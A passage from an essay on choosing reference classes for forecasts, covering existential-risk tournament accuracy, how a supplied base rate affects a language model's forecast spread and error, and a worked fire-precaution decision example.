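A better base rate for nuclear war would probably not have resolved the dispute about extinction. Dividing the medians in the table suggests that superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe about a 2% chance of leading to extinction, and experts about 7%. This rough calculation fits the Institute's view that the groups differed more about *nuclear winter*, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. No one has observed a nuclear winter, so forecasters had to rely on climate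 models whose accuracy they disputed.

Results are now available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of that progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. For a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

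Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This supports simple outside views, but many of the questions suited those rules because they were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risks, so the results give little reason to trust one side's choice of reference class over the other's.

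Expertise seems to help with forecasting some rare changes but not others. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

### Giving a class to a language model

A prompt that supplies one reference class hides this whole argument from the model. It may well make the model's answers steadier, because every run starts from the same number. Whether it makes them more accurate depends on the class, as a standard formula shows:

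average squared error = (average answer − correct answer)² + variance of the answers

Suppose the true probability of a fire at the new plant is 20%. Without a reference class, a model's answers average 20% across runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so their average squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. When the model is told that 5% of chemical plants have such fires, its answers average 6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Someone who saw only the answers would probably trust the second set more because it varies only a fifth as much, but its average squared error is twice as large, at 14² + 2² = 200.

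Existing experiments address parts of this problem. Fukushima and colleagues changed the reference class by telling Claude that its cases came from a quiz or a primary care clinic, but they scored its diagnoses, not its probabilities. Zeng and Zhang showed that a misleading number pulls a model's estimates toward it, but they presented the number as an earlier assessment, not as the rate for a class. Schoenegger and colleagues asked models to choose and weigh several reference classes, which made little difference to accuracy.

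Company records would suit an experiment on both the spread and the error of a model's forecasts, because every firm belongs to several classes with known statistics. Researchers could ask a model for the probability that a firm's sales will fall next year and give it the rate for all firms, the firm's industry, closely matched firms or an unsuitable group. Repeating the question with the same class would show how stable the answer is, and comparing answers across classes would show how much it depends on the choice of class. Once the firms published their results, researchers could measure accuracy with the Brier score.

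The prompt should include counts as well as rates, to test whether the model adjusts for the size of the class. In the fire example with *m* set at 50, the estimate is 7.5% for 2 fires in 10 plants and 15% for 20 fires in 100 plants, although the rate in both classes is 20%. A model that gives the same answer to both is not adjusting for the strength of the evidence behind the base rate.

### When the choice of class changes the decision

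Sometimes a decision-maker doesn't need to settle on a class. If a precaution would prevent a loss entirely, it is worth taking when

probability of the loss > cost of the precaution / size of the loss

Suppose a fire at the new plant would cost $100 million. A sprinkler system that costs $1 million is worth installing if the probability of a fire is above 1%, while one that costs $10 million is worth it only above 10%.

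| Basis for the estimate | Probability of a fire | $1 million system | $10 million system |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other plants | 5% | Install | Don't install |
| Both classes, with *m* = 50 | 7.5% | Install | Don't install |
| Similar plants | 20% | Install | Install |

Every estimate justifies the cheaper system, so arguing about the reference class would waste time. The same logic applies to the tournament, because a precaution worth taking at a 1% risk of extinction is also worth taking at 6%, if it would work equally well in both cases.

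For the more expensive system, the choice of class determines whether the company should install it. Installing it when the true probability is 5% wastes $5 million on average, while going without it when the true probability is 20% costs an extra $10 million on average. The estimate crosses the 10% threshold when *m* is 20, which corresponds to designs whose true fire rates typically differ from the average by about 5 percentage points. The company therefore needs to find out whether the typical difference is larger or smaller than that, rather than which class is "right".
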